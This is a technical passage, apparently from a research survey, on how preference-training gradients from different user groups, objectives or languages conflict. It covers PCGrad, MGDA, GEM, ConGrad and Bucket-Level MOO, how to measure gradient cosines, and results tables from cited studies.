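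The weighted sum can also preserve earlier preferences through the reference model. At equal weights the loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model favours $y_1$ as much as the reference does. If a developer trains on A, makes the result the new reference, and then trains on both groups equally, A's answer keeps the lead it had in that reference.

### Safeguard or veto?

For this pair, every value of $p$ is Pareto optimal, since any change raises one group's loss. A rule against harming anyone therefore gives no basis for choosing between the answers, and methods that follow it leave the model as it is. Liu and colleagues criticise MGDA and PCGrad because their results depend on the starting point. When the tasks are groups of users, this dependence becomes a question of fairness, because the starting model reflects the preferences of whoever supplied the earlier data.

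There is a reasonable case for protecting the status quo. Existing users may have built their work around the model's answers, and the developer may have promised them that updates would not make the model worse for them. Protection also helps small groups, whose losses could be outweighed by a larger group's gains in a weighted sum. New users are no worse off than when they arrived.

The objection is that a group should not get its way just because it arrived first. GEM would block B's preferred answer just as firmly if A had a hundred users and B had a hundred thousand, or if A cared only slightly about the answer and B cared a great deal. If a company collects its first preference data in its richest market, users in later markets get a model fitted to that market's preferences. For them, "no harm" means only that they do not become more dissatisfied.

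Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a formal argument for averaging. They divide people into user types, each with its own reward function. Preference comparisons show differences in reward but not its absolute level, so a rule such as maximising the lowest reward can give a different result when one type's rewards all shift by a constant. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards (plus a constant) avoids this problem, and they consider equal weight per person the natural choice. The proof does not cover rules that compare each group with its own starting point, because the constant cancels in that comparison. Shirali and colleagues also call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

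GEM's constraint protects A less when there is more than one pair, because it limits A's average loss and not the loss on each pair. Suppose the groups agree on one pair and disagree on another, and the two margins have perpendicular gradients. Training on A has left the probability of A's choice at 0.7 on both pairs, and GEM now trains on B. It can raise the probability on the agreed pair towards 1, which lowers A's loss there and offsets a higher loss on the disputed pair. A's average loss stays level as long as the two probabilities multiply to 0.49, so the probability of A's choice on the disputed pair can fall from 0.7 to almost 0.49. B's choice is then the more probable one on that pair, although A's average loss has not risen.

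### Telling the model who is asking

One model can satisfy both groups if the prompt contains something that distinguishes them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato attach a task descriptor, either a number or a paragraph of text, to every example, and note that the same input may need different outputs in different tasks. Yu and colleagues also give their networks a code for the task. To distinguish groups of users, the developer could add a group label, a stated preference or earlier messages to the prompt.

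Labeling the prompt with the user's group does not remove the conflict immediately. Let $v_A$ be the gradient of the margin when the prompt carries A's label, and $v_B$ the gradient when it carries B's. The cosine between the two groups' gradients is $-\cos(v_A, v_B)$. If the label has no effect on the model's computation, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are identical, so the cosine is still −1.

Suppose instead that the model responds slightly to the label, so that $\cos(v_A, v_B)$ is 0.95. PCGrad then leaves each group about a tenth of the gain it would get from its own gradient. The projection removes what $v_A$ and $v_B$ have in common and keeps what depends on the label, so the update trains the model to distinguish the groups. Ordinary joint training does the same when the two gradients are equally long, because the common parts cancel.

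Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea on two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, in *No Preference Left Behind*. Their groups were simulated holders of different opinions within one country. GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues, and survey answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa determined how often each opinion was preferred. With ordinary DPO, margins rose on pairs where the preferred response expressed the most common opinion, but on pairs that favoured the least common opinion they were negative and kept falling, so training made the model worse for the minority.

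GDPO makes the model state an opinion before it responds, and applies DPO to the response given that opinion. It also trains the model to state each opinion as often as people in the country hold it. With this method, margins rose for both the majority and the minority. With Pythia on the American data, the distance between the model's opinions and the survey's was 0.068, compared with 0.352 after DPO and 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning alone (0 is a perfect match). But GDPO reproduces the spread of opinion in a population and does not identify the person asking, so a user may still get an answer that suits someone else. To avoid this, the developer would have to supply that person's opinion in the prompt.

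### Missing and wrong labels

Collecting more comparisons does not solve the problem if the data do not record who made each one. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to identify the response with the highest average reward, because the same share of votes can come from mild preferences or from strong, opposed ones. In one of their examples, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of comparisons against each, so DPO ranks it first.

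Partial information about annotators helps. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer who knows which judgements came from the same person can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct DPO. If every type of annotator labels every pair, the developer can learn the best policy for the average reward, using a loss that includes only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any loss of this general form that learns the right policy must ignore disputed pairs. They tested their loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The model's ranking agreed with the average reward 71.7 per cent of the time, against 67.4 per cent for DPO on anonymous data. A developer could instead fit a reward model for each type, average their scores and relabel the pairs, which uses all the data but requires more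 training.

Wrong group labels do the most damage to small groups. Suppose A supplies 90 per cent of the examples of a disputed pair, B supplies 10 per cent, and one group label in ten is wrong. Examples from A that carry B's label make up 9 per cent of the data, as do B's own correctly labelled examples. The two cancel, so training under B's label ends at $p = 0.5$ and B gains nothing. Under A's label it ends at about 0.99. For B, the examples from A that carry its label are mislabelled pairs. Im and Li study such pairs more generally in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* and describe how generalisation declines as noise grows, for DPO and several related losses.

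If a user has the wrong label, the model gives them the answer meant for the other group, which may suit them even less than a compromise would. To handle users with no label, the developer can leave the label out of some training prompts, so the model learns to give the weighted compromise when there is no label. Shirali and colleagues add that one answer for everybody may still be preferable when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

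### How common are conflicting pairs?

Researchers have mostly counted conflicts between training objectives, not between groups of users. A pair of responses conflicts when, for example, one is more helpful and the other is less harmful. Li and colleagues found such conflicts in 53.8 per cent of pairs in BeaverTails, a safety dataset labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. In HelpSteer, which rates general answers on several qualities, the share was 11.9 per cent for three objectives and 17.9 per cent for five. Chen and colleagues report 60 per cent for Reddit summaries judged on quality and brevity.

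Li and colleagues also tested how much conflict matters. They drew equal-sized training sets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 per cent of pairs conflicted, and trained 7-billion-parameter models with two methods based on DPO. Average results fell on every objective as the share of conflicting pairs rose. One of the methods trains a separate model for each objective and then averages their parameters. With 90 per cent conflict, its results were close to those of the model before preference training, as one would expect if training had moved the two models' parameters in opposite directions. However, removing conflicting pairs narrowed the range of trade-offs that a developer could choose between.

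Their remedy is to look for a third response that beats both originals on both objectives. The model writes new responses, criticises and revises them, and keeps those that versions of itself trained with DPO score higher than both originals. It is then trained to prefer the new response to either original. On BeaverTails, this raised average scores over the baseline methods by 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. But the new responses were, on average, slightly less helpful than the originals that annotators had preferred for helpfulness, so not every response that passed the filter was better on both objectives. For user groups, the remedy could work when a better answer would satisfy everyone, but not when one group wants a yes and the other a no.

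Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, asked whether a developer can predict before training which objectives a model can improve together. They measured the share of pairs in conflict and the correlation between the two objectives' scores on responses from the reference model. They then trained models with different weights on helpfulness and a second objective.

| Second objective | Pairs in conflict (%) | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
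|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 2.7 | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 6.7 | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 20.2 | 0.10 | Two of five |
| Longer answers (HelpSteer) | 22.6 | −0.16 | One |
| Shorter answers (HelpSteer) | 77.4 | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 16.4 | 0.88 | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 18.1 | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 19.2 | 0.81 | None |

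The measurements worked fairly well on HelpSteer, which people rated, but failed on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. The UltraFeedback models wrote very long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 and fitted the predictions better, so at least part of the apparent conflict came from how the models generated text. They trained each model only once and used reward models as judges, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

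Counts of disagreements between user groups would need more careful interpretation, because annotators are inconsistent. If two groups have identical tastes but each annotator gives the typical answer only 80 per cent of the time, two annotators from different groups will still disagree on 32 per cent of pairs.

Two groups can disagree on most pairs without their overall gradients being strongly opposed. Suppose both groups label the same pairs and disagree on a share $q$ of them, and the gradients of the pairs' margins are equally long and perpendicular to one another. At the start of DPO training, the cosine between the groups' gradients is then $1 - 2q$. The 60 per cent conflict in the Reddit summaries would give a cosine of only −0.2, and the 53.8 per cent in BeaverTails about −0.08. The gradients could be much more strongly opposed if one group's choices on the disputed pairs all pushed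 the model in a similar direction, such as towards shorter answers.

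## How often do preference gradients really oppose each other?

In the last example, disagreement on 60 per cent of pairs gave a cosine of only −0.2. The cosines researchers have measured between preference gradients are even closer to zero, mostly within 0.01 of it. These measurements compare training objectives or tasks, not groups of users.

### Eight runs with almost no measured conflict

Bhandari and colleagues applied DPO to two objectives in turn in eight runs, using four datasets and both orders. One of these runs produced the loss of helpfulness after harmlessness training described earlier. At five to eight points in the second stage of each run, they computed the cosine between the gradients of the current and earlier objectives.

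The table shows the margin and share for the earlier objective through the second stage. The margin is measured relative to the original model and averaged over held-out pairs. As before, the share is the percentage of pairs with a positive margin.

| Dataset and order | Margin | Share (%) | Pairs that improved (%) | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | 0.731 to 0.228 | 66.1 to 55.4 | 39.3 | −0.007 |
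| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | 0.925 to 0.707 | 67.0 to 61.4 | 47.5 | −0.004 |
| HelpSteer2, verbose then coherent | 4.048 to 3.776 | 86.1 to 80.1 | 60.9 | 0.000 |
| HelpSteer2, coherent then verbose | 0.925 to 0.720 | 66.0 to 57.0 | 43.1 | −0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | 14.071 to 16.930 | 95.6 to 95.9 | 71.8 | −0.003 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | 0.622 to 1.230 | 67.3 to 57.4 | 51.3 | +0.028 |
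| UltraFeedback, instructions then honesty | 8.195 to 15.114 | 85.1 to 87.8 | 80.8 | +0.004 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty then instructions | 5.331 to 13.114 | 82.4 to 84.1 | 78.3 | −0.001 |

Training on harmlessness cut the helpfulness margin on HH-RLHF by more than two thirds, although the mean cosine was only −0.007. On UltraFeedback, training on the second objective also improved the first, whichever order they were in. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training on harmlessness after helpfulness doubled the average helpfulness margin but reduced the share of pairs with a positive margin by 10 percentage points.

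The fourth column uses another measure, the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. On HH-RLHF, this difference fell for about 61 per cent of helpfulness pairs during harmlessness training. It fell by 0.093 on average in the quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident, and did not change in the least confident quarter. Almost any disturbance could produce this pattern, since extreme values tend to move back towards the average. Regression to the average cannot explain every run, however, because on UltraFeedback the difference rose most in the most confident quarter.

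Unequal signal strength is one of several causes that Bhandari and colleagues consider more likely than direct opposition. It fits the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer and the harmlessness margin persisted through later training. On HH-RLHF, however, the two objectives reached similar margins in the first stage (0.731 and 0.925) and both margins fell in the second, so the explanation does not fit there.

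On HH-RLHF, training on one objective also harmed the other when there was no earlier DPO stage to forget. Training the original model on harmlessness alone lowered its helpfulness margin to −0.508, and training it on helpfulness alone lowered its harmlessness margin to −0.362. Opposed objectives would produce this pattern, but general damage to what the model had learned from instruction tuning might also produce it.

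### How to read a cosine of −0.007

Two random directions in the adapter's 84-million-parameter space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{84{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.0001, in magnitude, so a cosine of −0.007 could be a real signal even though it is close to zero.

Cosines between real gradients vary more than cosines between random directions. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, studied DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and generates images. They measured the cosine between the two tasks' gradients 200 times, each time using one preference pair per task. The mean was −0.0001 and the standard deviation was 0.0029, more than 20 times the spread for random directions. A value of −0.007 would still be unusual by this standard. But Bhandari and colleagues used a fixed reference batch, so any peculiarity of that batch affects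 every measurement in a run, and averaging does not remove it.

Noise also pulls cosines towards zero. If the noise in a batch gradient is $k$ times as long as the true gradient, two batches from the same group have a cosine of about $1/(1+k^2)$ instead of 1. Write $c_A$ and $c_B$ for these same-group cosines. The true cosine between the groups is then roughly

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) \approx \frac{\text{measured cosine}}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}} .$$

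Rao and Rachuri found same-task cosines of 0.040 for answering questions and 0.006 for generating images, so the correction multiplies their measured values by about 60. The mean cosine between the two tasks goes from −0.0001 to −0.006, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so their gradients do seem to be nearly perpendicular. In a 1-billion-parameter version of the model, the mean was −0.003 and 80 per cent of the measurements were negative. Rao and Rachuri call this mild conflict, but if the same correction applies, the true cosine is about −0.2.

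Gradients from larger batches are less noisy. If each batch had 32 pairs and each pair were as noisy as Rao and Rachuri found, a measured cosine of −0.007 would correspond to a true cosine between −0.01 and −0.04. Bhandari and colleagues trained on 32 pairs per step for HH-RLHF, but available memory limited the size of their reference batch, so the true cosine could be further from zero.

Small conflicts can add up over hundreds of steps, but the new group's gains add up too. For plain gradient steps on group B, the first-order rule gives

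$$\frac{\text{rise in A's loss}}{\text{fall in B's loss}} \approx -\cos(g_A, g_B)\,\frac{\lVert g_A\rVert}{\lVert g_B\rVert} .$$

If the gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.007, A loses 0.7 per cent of what B gains. The number of steps cancels out of this ratio, so it is the same for one step as for the 281 steps of each HH-RLHF stage.

The actual losses were far larger. During the second stage on HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin rose by 0.97 and the helpfulness margin fell by 0.50, about half as much. If margins follow the first-order rule and the two gradients were equally long, that ratio would require a cosine of about −0.5. So either the conflict was much stronger than the measured cosine indicates, or most of the harm came from effects that the rule omits, such as the drift that Bhandari and colleagues suspect.

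UltraFeedback's two objectives clearly agree, so it can be used to check the cosine measurement. After training on instruction-following alone, the share for honesty was 84.3 per cent, slightly higher than after training on honesty itself (82.4 per cent). In the second stage, training on honesty raised the honesty margin by 6.1 and the instruction-following margin by 6.9. The cosine should therefore have been strongly positive, but the measured value was +0.004. If the measurement missed agreement this strong, it could also have missed strong opposition, so the near-zero cosines are weak evidence for drift.

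Bhandari and colleagues also report that the second stage moved the adapter at right angles to its position after the first. This result adds little, because that position mostly reflects the random starting values of the matrix $V$ rather than what the model learned in the first stage. Those values alone would give the adapter a length of 48.9, and its length after the first stage was about 49 in all eight runs.

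Whatever the explanation, gradient surgery barely changes the update when the measured cosine is this small. At −0.007, projection removes a component only 0.7 per cent as long as the gradient and reduces the new group's gain by 0.005 per cent. If noise hides a larger conflict from the researcher, PCGrad and GEM will not detect it either, because they use the same noisy gradients.

In Rao and Rachuri's training runs, DPO on image questions alone raised the model's score on them from 2.49 to 2.75 out of 6. Training jointly on image generation with equal weights left the score at 2.49, and adding PCGrad gave 2.51, a difference well within the noise. They attribute the lack of improvement to unequal gradient sizes, since the gradient for generating images was about 14 times as large as the one for answering questions. DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens, and an image takes 576 tokens while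 an answer takes 30 to 100. A group of users whose preference pairs contain longer responses could gain extra influence in the same way. But reweighting the tasks to correct for gradient size raised the score only to between 2.50 and 2.53, so unequal size cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why reinforcement learning gradients may overlap less

How much two gradients overlap also depends on the training method. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on four reasoning tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a fixed expert response. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they mainly used, the model writes $G$ responses to each prompt and receives a reward for each. The weight $A_k$ of response $k$ is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation.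 If $S_k$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability, the update follows

$$g = \frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k S_k = \frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k\,(S_k - \bar S),$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of the $S_k$. The two forms are equal because the weights add up to zero. Anything that the gradients of all the responses have in common therefore cancels.

Suppose the good and bad responses have gradients $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, -1, 0)$ in one task, and $(10, 0, 1)$ and $(10, 0, -1)$ in another. Supervised training on the good responses gives two gradients with a cosine of 0.99. GRPO weights the good response by +1 and the bad one by −1, so averaging the weighted gradients in each task cancels the shared component and leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, which have a cosine of zero.

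DPO's gradient has the same form, apart from an overall factor, with the preferred response weighted +1 and the rejected one −1. This may be another reason Bhandari and colleagues found such small cosines. The similarity is only partial, because DPO usually takes its responses from a fixed dataset, where they can differ more than a model's own answers to one prompt. Zhu and colleagues analyse GRPO and a related method, PPO, but not DPO.

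Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected inner product between two tasks' gradients is at most $M_i M_j$ in size for supervised training and $V_i V_j$ for GRPO. $M$ bounds the typical length of an expert response's gradient, and $V$ bounds how much the gradients differ among responses to the same prompt. These are only upper bounds, so a smaller one for GRPO does not prove that its tasks interfere less. A short gradient also satisfies the bound whatever its direction. To show that the gradients are nearly perpendicular, they further assume that all tasks share one dominant direction, and that what remains after removing it is short and overlaps little between tasks. The assumption of little overlap is close to the conclusion they want to prove.

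The argument also does not explain why supervised training on one task made the model worse at others. A shared direction makes the tasks' supervised gradients agree, and by the first-order rule, training on one task should then improve the model at the others.

The experiments show a large difference. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the tasks either in sequence or mixed together.

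| Task | Before | Supervised, in sequence | Supervised, mixed | GRPO, in sequence | GRPO, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.1 | 78.2 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 85.2 |
| Science | 34.9 | 31.1 | 38.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 |
| Logic | 31.0 | 9.0 | 34.0 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
| Coding | 15.0 | 14.3 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 15.7 |

Training on the four tasks one after another lowered accuracy on all of them when the training was supervised, but raised it on all of them with GRPO. Under supervised training, accuracy fell most on logic. Ordinary forgetting cannot explain that drop, because logic was the last task trained on.

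Zhu and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model on each task and compared the parameter changes. The cosines between tasks were around 0.1 or more for supervised training and around 0.00001 for GRPO. But supervised training also moved the parameters about 250 times as far, used a learning rate three times as high, and learned from other models' answers. Smaller parameter changes usually do less damage whatever their direction, so they could explain much of GRPO's benefit even if the angles were the same.

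Reinforcement learning does not always avoid interference. When Zhu and colleagues added the changes from a model trained on logic games to those from their mathematics model, accuracy fell by 4.0 per cent on mathematics and 6.0 per cent on the games, compared with the separate models. Combining games with coding also made both worse. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that gradients were nearly perpendicular between algorithmic and algebra tasks, but positively aligned across all the tasks it tested on a model that handles images. The angle between gradients therefore depends on the tasks as well as the method.

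### Do cosines predict harm?

A gradient cosine is useful to a developer only if it helps predict which groups training will harm. *Geometry Conflict* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Qwen3 models that learned 14 academic subjects in sequence, using four training methods. Across 1,820 combinations of an old and a new subject, the rank correlation between the mean gradient cosine and the immediate change in the old subject's score was only 0.03.

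The 12 largest drops all occurred where the gradient cosines were positive, between 0.42 and 0.71. The worst was a 12.9-point drop in history after the model learned mathematics. Nine of the 12 came from that mathematics stage, so they are not independent. The subjects' gradients were generally well aligned, with average cosines of about 0.6, which fits the idea that supervised gradients share a common direction.

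Gradients predicted results better for whole training stages. The lowest cosine at a stage had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the average score on earlier subjects. But this figure pools models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models score higher anyway.

The link looks much stronger for individual questions. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questions the models had answered wrongly and checked whether they forgot questions they had answered correctly. They ranked the correctly answered questions that conflicted with the new data by the size of the inner product. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0 per cent of the third with the strongest conflict and 0.9 per cent of the third with the weakest. Part of this gap may come from gradient length, because questions a model only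 just gets right tend to have long gradients, which increase the size of the inner product, and are also easier to forget.

An average cosine near zero can therefore hide damage to individual examples, just as a stable average loss can.

### Measuring conflict between user groups

To test whether two groups' preferences conflict, a developer should have both groups judge the same responses to the same prompts. In HH-RLHF, fewer than 1 per cent of prompts appear under both objectives, so the cosine between the two gradients reflects differences in topic as well as in what annotators valued. The same problem arises when the groups speak different languages. With shared prompts, the developer can also count the response pairs on which the groups disagree and check whether the gradients on those pairs oppose each other as expected.

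The developer should take hundreds of measurements, not five to eight, each with fresh batches from both groups. The developer should also split each group at random into two halves and compute the cosine between the halves' gradients to correct for noise, including noise from inconsistent annotators. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled group labels shows how large a difference could arise by chance.

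The developer should record the values for each layer, because the inner product for the whole model is a sum over layers and can hide conflict in a few of them. Wang and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the layers with the most negative gradients were query and key projections, the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Rao and Rachuri saw no such concentration by depth, and their layer cosines all fell between −0.01 and +0.01. Before training starts, only the matrix $U$ in each LoRA layer gives any information, because the gradient of $V$ is exactly zero while $U$ is zero. Including $V$ in an average over matrices would make the conflict look smaller.

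Finally, the developer needs to compare the cosines with harm on held-out data. One way is to train a copy of the model on group B's preferences for a few hundred steps, using the optimiser intended for the real run, and measure the change in group A's held-out loss. A second copy, trained on unrelated preference pairs for the same number of steps, shows how much of that change comes from drift. The difference in group A's loss between the two copies estimates the harm specific to B's preferences. Repeating this for many pairs of groups would show whether the cosine predicts that harm well enough to be worth correcting.

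## Does conflict handling help when the groups speak different languages?

The most direct tests of gradient methods on language models use groups that speak different languages. The two most extensive are ConGrad, which applies PCGrad to preference training, and Bucket-Level MOO (multi-objective optimisation), which applies PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad to supervised fine-tuning. Both improved average results, but neither study shows that resolving conflict between languages caused the improvement.

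### How much do the gradients conflict?

*Gradient Vaccine* (2020) measured gradient conflict in a translation model trained on 25 languages, comparing the gradients of all its language pairs every 1,000 steps. *Gradient Vaccine* found that models did better when the gradients were more alike, according to *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2026).

Hoang and colleagues, who developed Bucket-Level MOO, measured cosines while fine-tuning models on English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. On Llama-3-8B, the cosines varied widely and were often negative. On Qwen3-8B, which handles these languages much better before fine-tuning, they were positive on average, with occasional sharp conflicts. Conflicts were most common in the early and late layers.

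The count by layer may overstate how widespread conflict is. Hoang and colleagues count a layer as conflicting at a given step if at least one of the 28 pairs of languages has a negative cosine. If each pair independently had only a 2 per cent chance of a negative cosine, the layer would count as conflicting at 43 per cent of steps. Each language also supplied only about 16 examples per step, so noise alone could make a small positive cosine come out negative.

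### ConGrad: using PCGrad to choose the data

Li and colleagues had no human preference data, so the model produced its own. In each of five rounds, it generated four responses to every prompt and scored them from 0 to 5, using the same English scoring instructions for all languages. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair. The model then trained on the pairs with a version of DPO that discourages long answers.

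ConGrad adds a filter to this procedure.

1. During each round of training, keep a running average of every language's gradient. After each batch in language $l$, with gradient $g_l$, update the average by $G_l \leftarrow \gamma G_l + (1-\gamma)\,g_l$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.
2. Apply PCGrad to the running averages and add up the results. Li and colleagues call the sum the consensus gradient.
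3. In the next round, compute the gradient of the loss on each new preference pair.
4. In each language, keep the half of the pairs whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity with the consensus gradient, and train on them in the ordinary way.

The first round has no running averages to draw on, so it uses every pair.

ConGrad uses PCGrad only to select data and never projects the gradient that updates the model, so PCGrad's first-order guarantee does not apply even with two groups. In the running example, where $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-3, 1)$, the consensus gradient is $(0.1, 1.3)$. A preference pair with gradient $(-1, 2)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the consensus, so ConGrad would probably keep it, but a step along that gradient raises A's loss by $\eta$. The filter also discards half of each language's pairs even when none of them conflicts with another language.

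Storing a full gradient for each of ten languages would take about 50 GB for Gemma-2-2B, at 2 bytes per number. ConGrad instead stores the running average of the gradient for each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices of rank 64, like a LoRA adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 1/32 of the space. After each batch, the method rebuilds one matrix at a time, adds the new gradient and compresses the result again. The gradients for ten languages take 3.3 GB per processor, and total training time rises by about 10 per cent.

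The compressed gradients had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, which was accurate enough for ranking pairs. When Li and colleagues reduced the rank from 64 to 8 on Llama-3-8B, the final result fell only from 73.2 to 71.9, but at rank 4 it fell to 67.5.

### Results in ten languages

Li and colleagues took the training prompts from a set of 1,000 English instructions, which they translated with Google Translate. In joint training, they used 100 different prompts for each language. For comparison, they also trained a separate model for each language on all 1,000.

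GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred the trained model's answer, so 50 means no change. "Reward filter" means keeping the half of the pairs with the largest difference between the model's own two scores. The Llama results come from the final round, and the Gemma results from each method's best round.

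| Language | Llama, separate models | Llama, all pairs | Llama, reward filter | Llama, ConGrad | Gemma, all pairs | Gemma, reward filter | Gemma, ConGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 52.5 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Chinese | 71.2 | 64.6 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 72.3 |
| Portuguese | 59.2 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 75.4 | 59.0 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| English | 55.8 | 54.6 | 58.9 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 63.5 |
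| Korean | 76.0 | 75.0 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| Spanish | 60.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 51.3 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| German | 64.0 | 63.0 | 66.3 | 71.5 | 56.8 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| Arabic | 71.3 | 64.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| Japanese | 76.5 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 82.0 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| French | 73.8 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Average | 66.1 | 66.5 | 70.6 | 73.2 | 59.5 | 67.7 | 69.2 |

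No language did worse with ConGrad than with joint training on all pairs. The gains in win rate ranged from 1.2 points for Arabic on Llama to 18.3 for Spanish on Gemma. The reported percentages imply 400 to 500 comparisons per language, which gives each win rate a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. The smallest gains could therefore be noise.

On Llama, Arabic scored 6 points lower under ConGrad than with a separate Arabic model. Joint training on all pairs also did worse than separate models in six of the ten languages. Li and colleagues designed this comparison to detect negative interference, but it cannot isolate that effect because each separate model had ten times as many prompts in its language. A shortage of Arabic data might explain the Arabic loss just as well. On Gemma, the separate models averaged only 49.1 in their best round and 38.1 in their last, so sharing a model clearly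 helped there.

The reward filter, which uses neither gradients nor information about conflict between languages, achieved most of ConGrad's gain over joint training, about 60 per cent on Llama and 85 per cent on Gemma. On Llama, it scored slightly higher than ConGrad after the third and fourth rounds. ConGrad had a clearer lead in the last round on Gemma (66.4 to 61.8), when both scores had fallen from their peaks.

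The two filters agreed on which pairs to keep only slightly more often than chance. An earlier version of *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filters had 214 pairs in common in the second round on Llama, compared with 197 expected from random selection. Each filter kept about 394 pairs, so the overlap was 54 per cent instead of 50. The experiment was also small. Each filter kept only 30 to 45 pairs per language, enough for two or three batches of 16, and the running gradient for the next round came from those batches.

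Training on fewer pairs does not explain the improvement, since a random half of the data gave 66.3 on Llama, almost the same as all of it. Training on the half with the lowest cosines gave 64.3. The cosine with the consensus gradient therefore does help identify useful pairs, but not necessarily because it measures conflict. A pair whose gradient is close to the average may simply be a clear, typical example, while a mislabelled pair's gradient would differ from the average.

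If no two running averages conflict, PCGrad changes nothing, and the consensus gradient is their plain sum. Li and colleagues do not report how often the averages conflicted. Comparing their method with a filter based on the plain sum could help show whether conflict handling matters, but they did not test one. Their results therefore support choosing pairs by gradient similarity but do not show that PCGrad contributed anything.

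They did test two ways of changing how much each language counts. One sampled languages according to the model's uncertainty about them, and scored 66.5 on Llama and 60.9 on Gemma. The other trained on the strongest languages before adding the rest, and scored 67.7 and 62.5. These results are only slightly better than plain joint training. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly found that changing when languages enter pretraining does not reduce interference.

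ConGrad also helped in languages outside the training data. In the final round on Llama, it beat joint training on all pairs by 8.8 points in Hindi, 3.3 in Vietnamese and 5.3 in Russian, although the reward filter did slightly better in Vietnamese. These gains cannot come from protecting those languages, since the consensus gradient contained nothing from them. A general improvement in the data is a more likely explanation. In another test, Li and colleagues added Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovenian and Slovak to the training languages, and in these four ConGrad scored 1.3 to 10.8 points higher than training on all pairs.

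### What the filter throws away

Li and colleagues give examples of pairs that the filter removed for conflicting with the consensus. One pair had a Chinese prompt for a description of a special dinner. The preferred answer described a family reunion with dumplings and a grandmother's secret recipe, and the rejected one described a fantasy banquet with roast beef and gem-encrusted walls. Another pair had an English prompt for an ice cream slogan, and the preferred answer used puns that do not translate.

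Li and colleagues accept that the Chinese pair is valid data. They attribute the conflict to a Western-centric consensus, often dominated by English data, although there were no more prompts in English than in any other language. Removing such pairs reduces conflict by removing a group's distinctive preferences. Training on the remaining pairs can raise the group's average result while the model learns less about how that group differs from everyone else.

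Keeping half the pairs in every language limits the damage, because a single ranking of all the pairs could have removed most of the pairs in a language that disagreed with the rest. But the pairs kept in each language are still those most like the pairs in other languages, which would often be the wrong half to keep for groups of users with different values.

### Resolving conflict one bucket at a time

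Bucket-Level MOO changes the training step itself. Hoang and colleagues divide the model's parameters into blocks of up to 500 million, called buckets, and resolve conflicts separately in each bucket. The following example uses eight languages and eight processors.

1. Each processor computes the loss on a batch in one language.
2. As the backward pass fills a bucket with gradients, the processors exchange that part of their gradients and compute the inner products between all the languages.
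3. MGDA, CAGrad or PCGrad uses these inner products to calculate a weight for each language. The three methods need no other information about the gradients.
4. Each processor multiplies its own gradient by its weight, and the sum becomes the update for the bucket. The processors then reuse the memory for the next bucket.

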